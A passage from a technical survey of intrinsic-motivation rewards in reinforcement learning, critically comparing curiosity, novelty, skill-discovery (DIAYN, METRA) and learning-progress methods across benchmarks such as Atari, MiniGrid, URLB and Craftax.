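Each average comes from five seeds, and the spread is often large. For state count against ICM in DoorKey with grid codes, a t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.19 for the first reward and p ≈ 0.04 for the third, before any correction for the number of comparisons. In FourRooms, entropy agents took an average of 2.5 million frames to find the first reward, with a standard deviation of 5.5 million. This is possible only if one run took about 12 million frames and the other four averaged about 20,000.

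DIAYN agents found the FourRooms goal first, after an average of 2,089 frames. The agents collected 2,048 frames before each update (128 in each of 16 parallel copies of the world), so much of the search took place before the networks had learned anything. Luck is therefore a simpler explanation than the one Kayal and colleagues suggest, which is that skills may help in a world of similar rooms.

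The evidence on movement is mostly visual. Kayal and colleagues made the maps from separate runs of 10 million frames in fixed layouts. They did not calculate distances between the agents' state visitation or test whether behaviour varied more between rewards than between seeds. The maps make a difference in behaviour plausible, particularly between state count and entropy, but don't show how large it is.

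### The noisy television

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem with prediction-error rewards to 1991. Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a reward, but soon proposed rewarding learning progress instead.

In the best-known demonstration, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) first trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. They withheld the signal that a game had ended, so dying only returned the agent to a familiar, predictable start. With ICM's features, the agents scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also creates new patterns that are hard to predict. In such games, an observer might struggle to tell an agent seeking surprise from one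 seeking points.

For the television experiment, Burda and colleagues used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents with only this task reward never found the room. Agents that also received a prediction-error reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel.

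Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably after much longer training. The inverse model did not solve the problem. It can help φ ignore noise unrelated to the agent, but here the agent changes the channel. The inverse model can only predict the button press from two images if its features register the change on the screen.

The published curves show how much task reward the agents earned, not how long they spent in front of the television. It is reasonable to infer from their slower learning that the television attracted them, and later studies measured its effect on movement more directly.

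### Bonuses that barely change the score

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that the choice of reward may matter little. Every agent used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and the study compared four intrinsic rewards with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

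The four rewards were ICM, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts, one using a probability model called CTS and the other using one called PixelCNN. A pseudo-count estimates how often an image has appeared from how much one more showing raises its probability under the model. For example, if the probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, the image counts as having appeared once in 100 frames.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far above ε-greedy. ICM gained much less. But on six other games with rare rewards, the intrinsic rewards gave no visible advantage, and ε-greedy clearly did best on Gravitar. Across 60 games, the intrinsic rewards helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. Neither tuning two of the intrinsic rewards on easier games nor training for a billion frames changed this.

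Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the benefit of an exploration reward. It stores past transitions and replays the most useful ones more often, so an agent can learn from a rare event without returning to it. Earlier studies had often combined a new intrinsic reward with a stronger learning algorithm or longer training, so it was hard to tell which change had caused the improvement.

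This evidence has two limits. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), the preliminary version, notes that its RND agents used only the reward formula, without other techniques that had been critical to RND's original results. The agents also shared a task reward, which gave them a common reason to play in the same way.

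The small average effect also hides large differences in individual games. After 50 million frames, CTS agents scored 4.6 on Robotank, while agents with the other three rewards scored about 60. On Seaquest, CTS agents scored 19,228 and PixelCNN agents 3,708. The CTS and PixelCNN pseudo-counts use the same reward formula but different probability models and weights. With five runs per game, some of these gaps may be due to chance.

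### Details that reverse the ranking

Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) studied the implementation details of intrinsic rewards in *RLeXplore*. They built eight intrinsic rewards into one software library, kept the PPO settings fixed and changed one feature of the reward code at a time. They ran each version with ten seeds, both on Super Mario Bros. without a task reward and on DoorKey with one.

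Normalising the observations had some of the largest effects. The usual method subtracts the running average of past observations and divides by their standard deviation. Without it, RND agents scored zero in Super Mario Bros. If the inputs are badly scaled, RND's random target network can give nearly the same output for every image, leaving the predictor almost no differences to learn.

For almost all the rewards, the agents also failed to explore unless the size of the reward was normalised in some way. The starting weights of the extra networks mattered too. For RND, orthogonal initialisation of these weights worked better than uniform initialisation in Super Mario Bros. but worse in DoorKey. No single update rate for the extra networks was best everywhere.

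Together, such choices can reverse a ranking. Yuan and colleagues compared their results on the 16 × 16 DoorKey task with those of earlier implementations. One of the rewards was *RIDE* (2020), which favours actions that greatly change the observation's features.

| Reward | Success in earlier work | Success in RLeXplore |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 0% | 60% |
| RND | 0% | 60% |
| RIDE | 25% | 12% |

A researcher using the earlier results would choose RIDE, and one using the newer results would choose ICM or RND.

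How an agent combines its rewards also affects its performance. Many agents learn to estimate a single future total for task and intrinsic rewards together. Yuan and colleagues found that agents that estimated the two totals separately did much better in a maze that stayed the same throughout training. When each episode used one of 200 mazes, agents without an intrinsic reward solved about half of them, and adding intrinsic rewards helped little.

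These results show that coding choices can have effects as large as those researchers attribute to the formula, but they do not show that the formula is unimportant.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Agents that score alike in one environment can score differently when it changes. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that several exploration methods scored about the same on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge. It also tested versions in which the game was more likely to repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. At higher levels of this noise, a count-based reward did better than RND.

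*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured coverage as well as score. Its agents drove a car in a valley, with three small task rewards at random places. To measure coverage, the study divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and recorded the share each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
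|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error with ICM's features | 91% | 13% |
| Distance between successive states | 89% | 32% |
| Distance from earlier states in the episode | 82% | 54% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |

The disagreement and prediction-error agents had almost the same coverage without noise, but with noise the disagreement agents visited nearly five times as many cells. The car cannot move during the noise action, so the prediction-error agents' low coverage suggests that they used that action heavily. The averages cover five seeds, but the gap is far larger than the spread between runs, about 3 to 5 percentage points.

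The disagreement reward is the variance among several networks' predictions of the next state. With enough data, all of them predict the average of the noise, so the variance disappears. The learning-progress reward compares the current model's error with a separate network's estimate of the previous version's error. Both errors remain high for noise, so the difference between them stays small.

Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain and that, under certain assumptions, the two are zero in the same cases. This is weaker than their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which means that the two should rise and fall together. Two observations with equal information gain can earn different rewards, so agents trained on this reward may choose differently from agents trained on information gain.

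Hou and colleagues also tested a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, using ten seeds. In the version without random images, agents rewarded for distance from earlier states visited 1,276 places, and the published averages imply about 1,269 for agents rewarded for learning progress. The learning-progress agents visited the most places when one wall showed random pixels and when standing still produced a random picture. Hou and colleagues designed the learning-progress method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

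### Rewards that reset every episode

Two agents can use the same reward formula but apply it to different amounts of their past. A lifelong reward depends on all the agent's training so far, while an episodic reward depends only on the current episode. If the nth pass through a doorway earns 1/√n, the 10,000th pass earns 0.01 under a lifelong count, but the first pass in every episode earns 1 under an episodic count. The lifelong agent therefore gradually loses its incentive to explore familiar areas, while the episodic agent has an incentive to tour them in every episode.

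Episodic rewards tend to do better than lifelong rewards when episodes share little structure, and worse when they share more, according to *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023). Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that episodic rewards mattered more than lifelong ones in MiniGrid, where most tasks have a new layout in each episode.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave agents a random level of Super Mario Bros. in each episode. The best single rewards were RIDE and E3B, which both have episodic memory, and the best pair was RIDE with E3B. Kayal and colleagues used a lifelong count, so their results may not apply to episodic counts.

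### Where the older findings stand

The Atari comparison remains good evidence that the intrinsic rewards it tested rarely raised scores when agents already had a strong learning algorithm and a task reward, but it does not cover later methods. None of its agents had a positive score on Pitfall! after 50 million frames, whereas *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) solved the game with a novelty reward and better features for judging what is new.

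The noisy-television problem also remains. Hou and colleagues confirmed it for prediction error with ICM's features, but showed that disagreement and learning progress are less vulnerable.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards actions after which the agent could end up in many different states it has visited before, whereas novelty rewards favour unvisited states.

Coverage is a better guide to such differences than score, but it doesn't measure what an agent has learned. An agent could visit every square of a room without finding out what the levers in it do. Viteri and colleagues propose comparing agents by how well each agent's recorded experience could replace the experience it would have gained by following other policies. Two agents with equal coverage could still differ greatly by that standard.

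## Skill-learning agents and tests of what they can do after training

Coverage measures where an agent has been, but designers often care more about what it can do after training. To test whether the behaviours learned through skill discovery are useful later, researchers give the agents new tasks. They test exploration agents in the same way.

### How DIAYN learns skills

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which trains an agent by repeating five steps:

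1. At the start of an episode, draw a skill label z at random, with every label equally likely.
2. Act for the whole episode using a policy that receives both the state and the label.
3. At each step, compute the reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), from the discriminator's estimate of the label.
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward, with a small bonus for choosing actions at random.
5. Update the discriminator to guess the labels better.

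Suppose a robot happens to lean left slightly more often under label 7 than under other labels. The discriminator learns to associate leaning left with label 7, so leaning left earns more reward under that label. The robot then leans further, which makes the label easier to guess.

This process increases the mutual information between labels and states, I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S), which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the label. The discriminator receives states as input, not actions, because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer cannot tell how hard a robot is gripping a cup that does not move.

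Keeping the skill labels equally likely also helps keep more skills in use. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, instead learned how often to use each skill. The skills that were already distinctive got most of the practice, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

With DIAYN and no task reward, a simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive.

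### Distinguishable skills that barely move

The reward depends on whether the discriminator can tell skills apart, which it can do from a tiny difference. Suppose an agent with two labels starts at square 0 of a corridor numbered from −50 to 50. It steps to square −1 under label 1 and to square 1 under label 2, then stays there. The discriminator can then identify the label with certainty, so the reward is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. The agent would earn the same reward by walking to a different end of the corridor under each label.

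Eysenbach and colleagues included the bonus for random actions partly to address this problem. An agent that acts randomly near the border between two skills may stray into the other skill's territory, so it does better to stay away from the border. In the corridor, though, the bonus is a weak incentive. Suppose the agent can step left, step right or stay, and the bonus has the paper's weight of 0.1. Skills that wander over the ten nearest squares on their own side earn a bonus of about 0.104 per step, compared with about 0.109 for skills that wander over all fifty.

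### Rewarding predictable movement or distance

DADS, short for dynamics-aware discovery of skills, replaces the discriminator with a model that predicts the next state. Its reward is

log q(s′|s,z) − log [average of q(s′|s,z′) over other labels z′],

which is high when the next state is easy to predict from the label and hard to predict without it. If one skill always steps left and the other always steps right, the reward is again about ln 2. DADS discourages erratic skills, but pacing between two squares can be as predictable as walking to the end of the corridor.

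Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, made distance part of the reward. Their measure is temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, under the constraint that φ changes by at most 1 in a single step. The reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where z is now a direction. The agent earns most by moving as far as it can in that direction.

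In the corridor, φ can be the number of the square, and z can be −1 or 1. A skill that takes one step and stops earns a total of 1, while a skill that walks to the end earns 50. The terms for the squares in between cancel in the total, as in the shaping theorem, but here the term for the final state remains and provides the whole incentive.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information is still a sound objective for skill discovery, although METRA's success seemed to show otherwise. They prove that METRA's way of training φ approximates a standard method of maximising mutual information, and that its reward for the policy amounts to mutual information plus an exploration bonus. They also point out that METRA in practice limits only the average squared change in φ, so an individual step can exceed the limit.

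Their own method, contrastive successor features, keeps METRA's reward but trains φ differently. It adjusts φ so that each movement matches its own label better than other labels, and it estimates the value of actions by predicting future changes in φ. On six control tasks, it performed about as well as METRA in exploration and later tasks.

### Differences within an agent and between agents

In skill discovery, a high discriminator score shows that an agent's skills differ from each other. It is easy to mistake this for evidence that the agent as a whole behaves differently from an exploration agent, which the score doesn't measure.

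Suppose the two corridor skills each spread their time evenly over their own side. They never visit the same square after the start, so the total variation distance between them is 1. But averaged over both labels, the agent visits all the squares almost equally, as a novelty agent would. An observer could still tell the two agents apart by watching whole episodes, because the skill-learning agent never crosses the middle.

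This is close to what DIAYN should learn in an ideal case. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that two skills have the greatest possible mutual information with the states when each skill covers half of a square grid evenly. The skills that stop at squares −1 and 1 are just as far from each other, but their average visits are 0.98 away from the novelty agent's.

Experiments also find differences between the two kinds of agent, though not all the comparisons are fair. In MiniGrid, DIAYN agents concentrated on corners and other small areas. Eysenbach and colleagues compared DIAYN with VIME, an exploration method based on information gain, on running, jumping and moving away from the start. Some DIAYN skills did well on each measure, while the single VIME policy did poorly on all three. This comparison is biased towards DIAYN, because the best of many skills will often beat one policy even if none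 of the skills explores especially well.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, mostly with eight seeds. Exploration agents trained on rewards such as ICM and RND mostly moved chaotically. METRA agents ran in many directions, and METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images. Park and colleagues explain that a body with many joints can take a practically endless number of poses, so an agent can keep finding new ones without going anywhere.

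The exploration agents differed from METRA in their learning algorithms as well as their rewards, so Park and colleagues compared them by hours of computing time. For the moving robots, they also measured coverage by position on the ground, which suits a reward for distance. An agent that stayed on one spot would score badly even if it tried thousands of leg poses.

### What mutual-information skills can cover

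*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that there is a limit to what adding more labels can achieve. More labels might help with skills that barely move because, in the corridor, 101 labels would each need a separate square to be perfectly distinguishable.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner. A set of skills that could solve every task with such a reward would therefore need to include every corner.

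Skills that maximise mutual information lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some task. They all have the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the skills' average state visitation. Each new skill adds a condition that this average must satisfy, so a world with |S| states usually allows at most |S| different skills. Any further labels duplicate existing skills.

The number of corners can be as high as |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. Ten states and four actions allow up to 1,048,576 corners but at most ten skills. There can also be fewer skills than states, and the paper gives an example with three states and two skills.

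Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result. Suppose an agent must adapt to an unknown task, and the difficulty of adapting is measured by the divergence between its old and new state visitation. Starting from the average state visitation of the skills then minimises the worst-case difficulty. This assumes that the agent can adjust its state visitation directly, whereas real agents adjust the weights of a network and have to discover how this changes which states they visit.

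### The 2021 benchmark

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to compare skill-learning and exploration agents on later tasks. During pre-training, an agent practises for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward. During fine-tuning, it keeps its networks and trains for 100,000 steps on a task reward.

The benchmark has three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each has four tasks, such as standing, running or reaching for a target. Laskin and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for eight intrinsic rewards and ran ten seeds of each:

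- ICM, RND and disagreement are based on prediction.
- APT and ProtoRL reward observations that are far from their nearest neighbours among a sample of others, which spreads out the agent's visits.
- DIAYN, SMM and APS train skills, and the last two also reward varied states.

The best agents reached 40–70% of the score of agents trained on the task itself for two million steps. Among agents that received exact joint positions and speeds, those with no pre-training did about as well as most of the others. Pre-training helped more when agents received camera images, but no reward was best for both kinds of input. In nine of 18 comparisons, longer pre-training brought no improvement or made the results worse.

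The skill-learning methods did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues suggest that these methods had too few skills, since DIAYN had only 16 labels. A robot can make 16 labels easy to guess by lying on the ground in 16 different positions, much as the corridor agent needs only 16 squares. In some earlier tests, episodes ended when the robot fell, which indirectly taught it to stay upright. That may explain DIAYN's success with the hopper, but it is a weaker explanation for the half-cheetah, whose skills included flopping onto its nose.

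Rewards of the same type could also lead to very different results. On the four-legged walking task with exact joint information, agents pre-trained with RND scored 826, those pre-trained with disagreement scored 721, and those pre-trained with ICM scored 143. Agents with no pre-training scored 229, which was higher than the ICM score.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal results from camera images, using agents that learn a model of the world and practise inside it. The learning algorithm therefore probably caused much of the earlier shortfall. The paper also notes a weakness of the benchmark. The environment is almost identical in both phases, so a model learned in the first phase remains accurate in the second.

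### Twenty-four rewards with one kind of world model

Keller and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026. They tested 24 intrinsic rewards in agents based on DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent, and three ways of training the agents' world model. The model learned to reconstruct the agent's observations, to predict a compressed description of the next observation, or to match a compressed description of the current one.

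The rewards included nine that they classed as curiosity, four as entropy and 11 as competency.

The main tests used 25 movement tasks, a walker that practised in a standing task before being tested on walking and running, and Craftax Classic, a game about gathering resources and making tools. Agents explored for one million steps in the movement tasks and five million in Craftax.

In the zero-shot test, a separate policy learned the task inside the world model, without collecting any experience for that task. On the movement tasks, many intrinsic rewards led to scores as high as those of agents trained on the task. In Craftax, the best intrinsic reward reached 51%, and many of the entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration.

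In the adaptation test, the agents kept their world model and recorded experience but started with a new task policy. They practised the task for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax. Never Give Up, which multiplies an episodic novelty reward by a lifelong one, gave the best result in Craftax. Its agents scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for agents trained from scratch for the same number of task steps.

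Training from scratch took about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, so pre-training reduced the task practice needed by a factor of about six. But the pre-trained agents used more steps in total, 5.5 million including the five million steps of exploration.

Keller and colleagues also averaged the gains from pre-training over nine combinations of test and world model. The table gives some of these gains as a percentage of the score of agents trained fully on the task.

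| Intrinsic reward | Family in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Variant of APT | Entropy | −1.7% |
| ProtoRL | Entropy | 25.8% |

Both entropy rewards are higher for observations that are far from their neighbours, yet their gains are the highest and lowest in the table. The features used to measure distance may explain much of this gap, as they did in earlier comparisons.

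Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity was the strongest family overall. Its average rank was 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. But these averages include only the best four rewards in each family, chosen using the same results. This selection removed the weakest curiosity and competency rewards but no entropy rewards, because there were only four.

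The low rank of competency is also weak evidence against skill learning. The task policies did not receive the skill labels, so they could not use skills the agent had already learned. The study tested only one possible benefit of practising skills, that it produces useful experience for a world model. The four empowerment rewards in this family did not train skills.

### What a transfer score cannot show

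Two agents can behave differently during training and still get the same transfer score, as with other final scores. Suppose one agent explores the left half of the corridor and then the right, while another keeps crossing from end to end. Once both have tried every action in every square, they can build the same model of the corridor and solve any later task equally well.

The 2021 benchmark may contain cases like this. When the robot arm had to reach a target at the top right, agents pre-trained with ICM, disagreement, RND, APT and ProtoRL all scored between 135 and 140. Agents with no pre-training scored 94, and DIAYN agents scored 19. The first five rewards helped about equally, but we cannot tell from the scores whether those agents had moved the arm in similar ways.

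A difference in scores also does not always come from a difference in behaviour. Laskin and colleagues also passed on the network that estimates future reward, which had learned to predict intrinsic reward, so two agents could have moved the same way during pre-training but started the task with different estimates. Keller and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting with new task networks.

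Their scores still depended on how they were tested. In Craftax, the task policy adapted worse when it received 500,000 updates inside the world model before practising the real task than when it received 5,000. With the walker and camera images, more updates helped.

Averaging results across tasks can hide differences between intrinsic rewards. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with RND learned to operate the microwave every time. Only ProtoRL agents ever managed the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts, and no intrinsic reward led to success with the hinged cabinet.

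## Challenge-seeking agents and experiments on task choice

Transfer tests measure what an agent can do after training. The agent's choice of what to practise is also behaviour, and it is the easiest kind to compare because an experimenter can offer several tasks and count how often the agent picks each one. Challenge-seeking rewards apply directly to this choice.

### Four rules for choosing a task

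Let p be the agent's current chance of succeeding at a task. Four simple rewards for choosing that task are:

- **Success**: p.
- **Difficulty**: 1 − p, a version of the incompetence formula described earlier.
- **Intermediate difficulty**: p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5.
- **Learning progress**: the size of the recent change in p, whether up or down. Counting declines brings the agent back to skills it is forgetting.

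Suppose an agent can choose among four tasks, A to D. Task B is a coin toss, so practice doesn't help, and only task C is getting easier with practice.

| Task | Chance of success | Success | Difficulty | Intermediate difficulty | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, steady | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 50%, steady | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 30%, up from 20% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
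| D | 2%, steady | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

An agent that always chooses the task with the highest reward picks A if it is rewarded for success, D for difficulty, B for intermediate difficulty and C for learning progress. A single choice is therefore enough to identify its reward.

If the experimenter offers only A and C, the agents seeking difficulty, intermediate difficulty and learning progress all choose C, so the experiment can rule out success-seeking but cannot distinguish the other three rewards. Adding two more pairs distinguishes them. Only the agents seeking difficulty and learning progress choose C over B, and only the difficulty-seeking agent chooses D over C.

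Observing the agents for longer also helps tell them apart. If the success rate on C rises to 90% and stays there, learning progress on C falls to zero and the learning-progress agent no longer prefers it. The difficulty-seeking agent stays with D throughout.

### Progress is hard to measure

In the table, the agent knows p exactly, but a real agent has to estimate it from successes and failures. Suppose it compares its success rates in two successive blocks of 20 attempts. On the coin toss, the two rates will differ by about 0.13 on average through luck. On C, where the true improvement is 0.10, the average measured change is about 0.14. The coin toss therefore looks almost as promising as the task the agent is learning. With blocks of 200 attempts and the same true improvement, the average changes are 0.04 on the coin toss and 0.10 on C, but the agent takes ten times as long to notice a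 change.

Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, describe how the robot-arm system CURIOUS turns such estimates into choices. It selects group i of N groups of goals with probability

ε/N + (1 − ε)·|LP_i| / Σ|LP_j|,

where LP is the estimated learning progress and ε sets the share of random choices. Applied to the four tasks with ε = 0.2 and exact values, this rule picks C 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. If the agent instead uses the average estimates from blocks of 20, it picks C about 37% of the time and B about 34%. An observer might then conclude that the agent sought intermediate difficulty.

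### Fourteen rewards and a set of distractors

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared many rewards in a setting where the agent only has to choose what to learn about. There is a single state, and each action draws a number from a different source. A separate predictor for each source estimates its average, using the update

w ← w + α(c − w),

where w is the estimate, c is the number drawn and α is the step size. The agent computes its intrinsic reward from the predictor's errors or estimates, and a simple choice algorithm learns which actions earn the most. Good choices keep the average error of all the predictors low.

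The first problem had four sources. One was constant, one drifted at random, and two were distractors that varied widely around a fixed average of zero. A sensible agent tries them all, soon drops the constant source, and drops the distractors once it has learned their averages. It then spends most of its time on the drifting source, because that is the only one it can keep learning about.

Linke and colleagues tried 14 rewards but reported results for only ten, because the other four performed poorly. They left out novelty based on visit counts, since it would lead the agent to sample every source equally. For each reward, they tested many combinations of settings, ran each combination 200 times and reported the one with the lowest prediction error.

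They also varied the predictors. Some had a fixed step size, and others used Autostep, which lowers the step size when errors keep changing sign and keeps it high when they mostly have the same sign. The table shows what the agents eventually preferred under six of the rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Fixed step size | Autostep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | How far the estimate moved | Distractors | Drifting source |
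| Bayesian surprise | How far the learner's beliefs moved | Distractors | Drifting source |
| Expected error | Size of the average recent error | Drifting source | Nearly equal choices |
| Unexpected demon error | The same, divided by the errors' spread | Drifting source | Drifting source |
| Variance of prediction | How much the estimate varies | Drifting source | Drifting source |
| Error derivative | Change in average squared error | Drifting source, but varied between runs | Nearly equal choices |

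Changing the predictors reversed some of the comparisons between rewards. With fixed step sizes, noise misled agents rewarded for weight change but not those rewarded for expected error. With Autostep, rewarding weight change led to the right choices and rewarding expected error did not.

The weight-change reward depends heavily on the learner because it equals the step size, α, times the size of the error. If α is fixed at 0.1 and the agent samples a source at every step, the reward per step is about 0.08 for a distractor and 0.06 for the drifting source. The distractor gives more reward even though its predictor is only fitting noise. Suppose instead that Autostep lowers α to 0.001 for the distractor and keeps it at 0.5, its maximum, for the drifting source. The rewards are then about 0.0008 for the distractor and 0.15 for the drifting source.

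The error derivative is a form of learning progress, and its poor results show a limit of rewarding improvement. A predictor that follows a drifting source well keeps learning, but its error stays small and steady, so the reward is low. With fixed step sizes, only one of 12 averaging windows led to the right preference, and with Autostep none did. Slowing the predictors made the agent choose the drifting source more often, but their predictions were worse.

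Different rewards could also lead to almost the same performance. With Autostep, the overall error was 0.108 for weight change, 0.109 for unexpected demon error and 0.110 for uncertainty change, another variance-based reward. It was 0.124 for the error derivative and 0.292 for squared error.

The leading rewards performed differently on a harder problem with eight sources. One source occasionally jumped by a large amount and then stayed still. Agents rewarded for Bayesian surprise or variance of prediction eventually sampled it almost all the time, and their predictions were worse than those of an agent that chose at random. Agents rewarded for weight change divided their time among the jumping source and two drifting ones, and had the lowest error. Linke and colleagues attribute the failure of Bayesian surprise to their approximation of it, which assumed that every source followed a bell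 curve.

They conclude that designers should improve the learners and keep the rewards simple. The evidence is strong within the testbed, and repeating the first problem with another choice algorithm gave broadly similar results. But the agents never had to travel to a source, and learning about one source never helped with another.

### Choosing which skill to practise

In *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013) tested choices among physical skills. A simulated arm with two joints could practise reaching for any of eight objects. Two took fewer than 2,000 trials to learn, two took more than 20,000, and four were out of reach. Each object had its own controller, which earned a reward of 1 for touching it. The intrinsic reward affected only the choice of which controller to train next.

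The knowledge-based version rewarded errors in predicting the arm's next position. The competence-based versions predicted only whether the arm would reach its target, but differed in the predictor's input. The simplest version was the task predictor, and its only input was which object was the target. If it gave success a probability of P, the reward was 1 − P when the arm succeeded and 0 when it failed.

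With the task predictor, the arm reached an average success rate of 95% on the four learnable objects after about 130,000 trials. With the knowledge-based reward, it reached only 91% in 400,000 trials, slightly less than the 93% it reached by choosing objects at random. These figures are averages over 180 runs of each version.

The agents' choices of what to practise explain the gap. The knowledge-based agent chose all eight objects about equally often, because an unexpected arm position could occur during any attempt. The task-predictor agent practised the easy objects briefly, moved on to the hard ones and chose almost at random once it had learned them all. Some other competence-based predictors learned too slowly, so the agent kept practising objects it had already mastered. Others came to predict success before the arm could achieve it reliably, so the reward faded too early.

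Santucci and colleagues conclude that a reward works better the more closely it follows the agent's actual competence. Their comparison is less favourable to learning progress than it may seem, because once the task predictor is accurate, P equals p and the average reward is p(1 − p), the formula for intermediate difficulty. This reward works well for the arm because every object is either learnable or impossible. In the four-task example, it would give an average of 0.25 for the coin toss forever, and 0.24 for C if the predictor's estimate were still the old success rate of 20%.

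Santucci and colleagues recognise this weakness of prediction error when success depends on chance, so they also tested rewards for improvement in prediction error. The task predictor was again the best version, but it took longer than before and was more sensitive to its learning rate. None of the objects responded at random, like a coin toss, so the experiment showed the drawbacks of rewarding improvement but did not test the situation where it helps most.

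### Agents that propose their own goals

The arm had a fixed list of tasks, but other agents generate goals as they learn. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) splits the agent into a "teacher" network that proposes goals and a "student" network that tries to reach them. In MiniGrid's grid worlds, a goal is a square whose contents must change, for example when the student walks onto it, picks up a key or opens a door.

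The student receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which counts for less the later it comes. The teacher gains α if the student succeeds in at least t* steps and loses β if the student takes fewer steps or fails. With t* = 10, for example, the teacher gains α for a goal that takes 14 steps and loses β for one that takes six. The threshold t* rises by one whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row, taking more than t* steps each time, so the goals become harder as the student improves.

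This reward favors intermediate difficulty, measured in steps rather than the chance of success. It does not measure learning directly, so the teacher can keep earning it for a distant square after the student has learned to reach that square reliably in 14 steps. Campero and colleagues contrast their teacher with an earlier one that selects the tasks on which a student's performance is changing fastest.

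In 114 experiments on six MiniGrid tasks, AMIGo was the only method to obtain any task reward on some of the hardest tasks. This is good evidence that proposing goals can help an agent explore. It is weaker evidence for this definition of challenge, because the teacher and student networks both also received the task reward, and the teacher earned an extra reward for goals whose squares changed between episodes.

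Unsupervised environment design, which Lintunen and colleagues also review, can choose tasks by the gap in performance between the current agent and the best possible one. The coin toss scores zero because even a perfect agent wins only half the time. Task D scores high if a perfect agent could master it, even though the current agent is making no progress on it. Designers rarely know how well a perfect agent would do, so they have to approximate it.

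### Predicting progress from the wording of a goal

An agent with thousands of possible goals cannot practise each one often enough to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem for an agent built on a language model. The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text world whose goals belong to hidden families that common-sense knowledge can reveal.

MAGELLAN works in four steps:

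1. A copy of the language model reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of achieving it.
2. The copy trains on the outcomes of recent attempts. Because it represents similar goals in similar ways, an attempt at one goal also changes its estimates for related goals.
3. The system saves earlier versions of the estimator. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the current estimate and an old one.
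4. The agent picks goals in proportion to this difference, with some random choices. The share of random choices falls from 100% to 20% during training.

Gaven and colleagues compared this with four other ways to estimate learning progress. Two regularly stopped training to test the agent, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. The other two used only the results of goals the agent had just practised, which takes little computation but misses improvement on related goals. One method of each type used groups of goals that experts had defined in advance.

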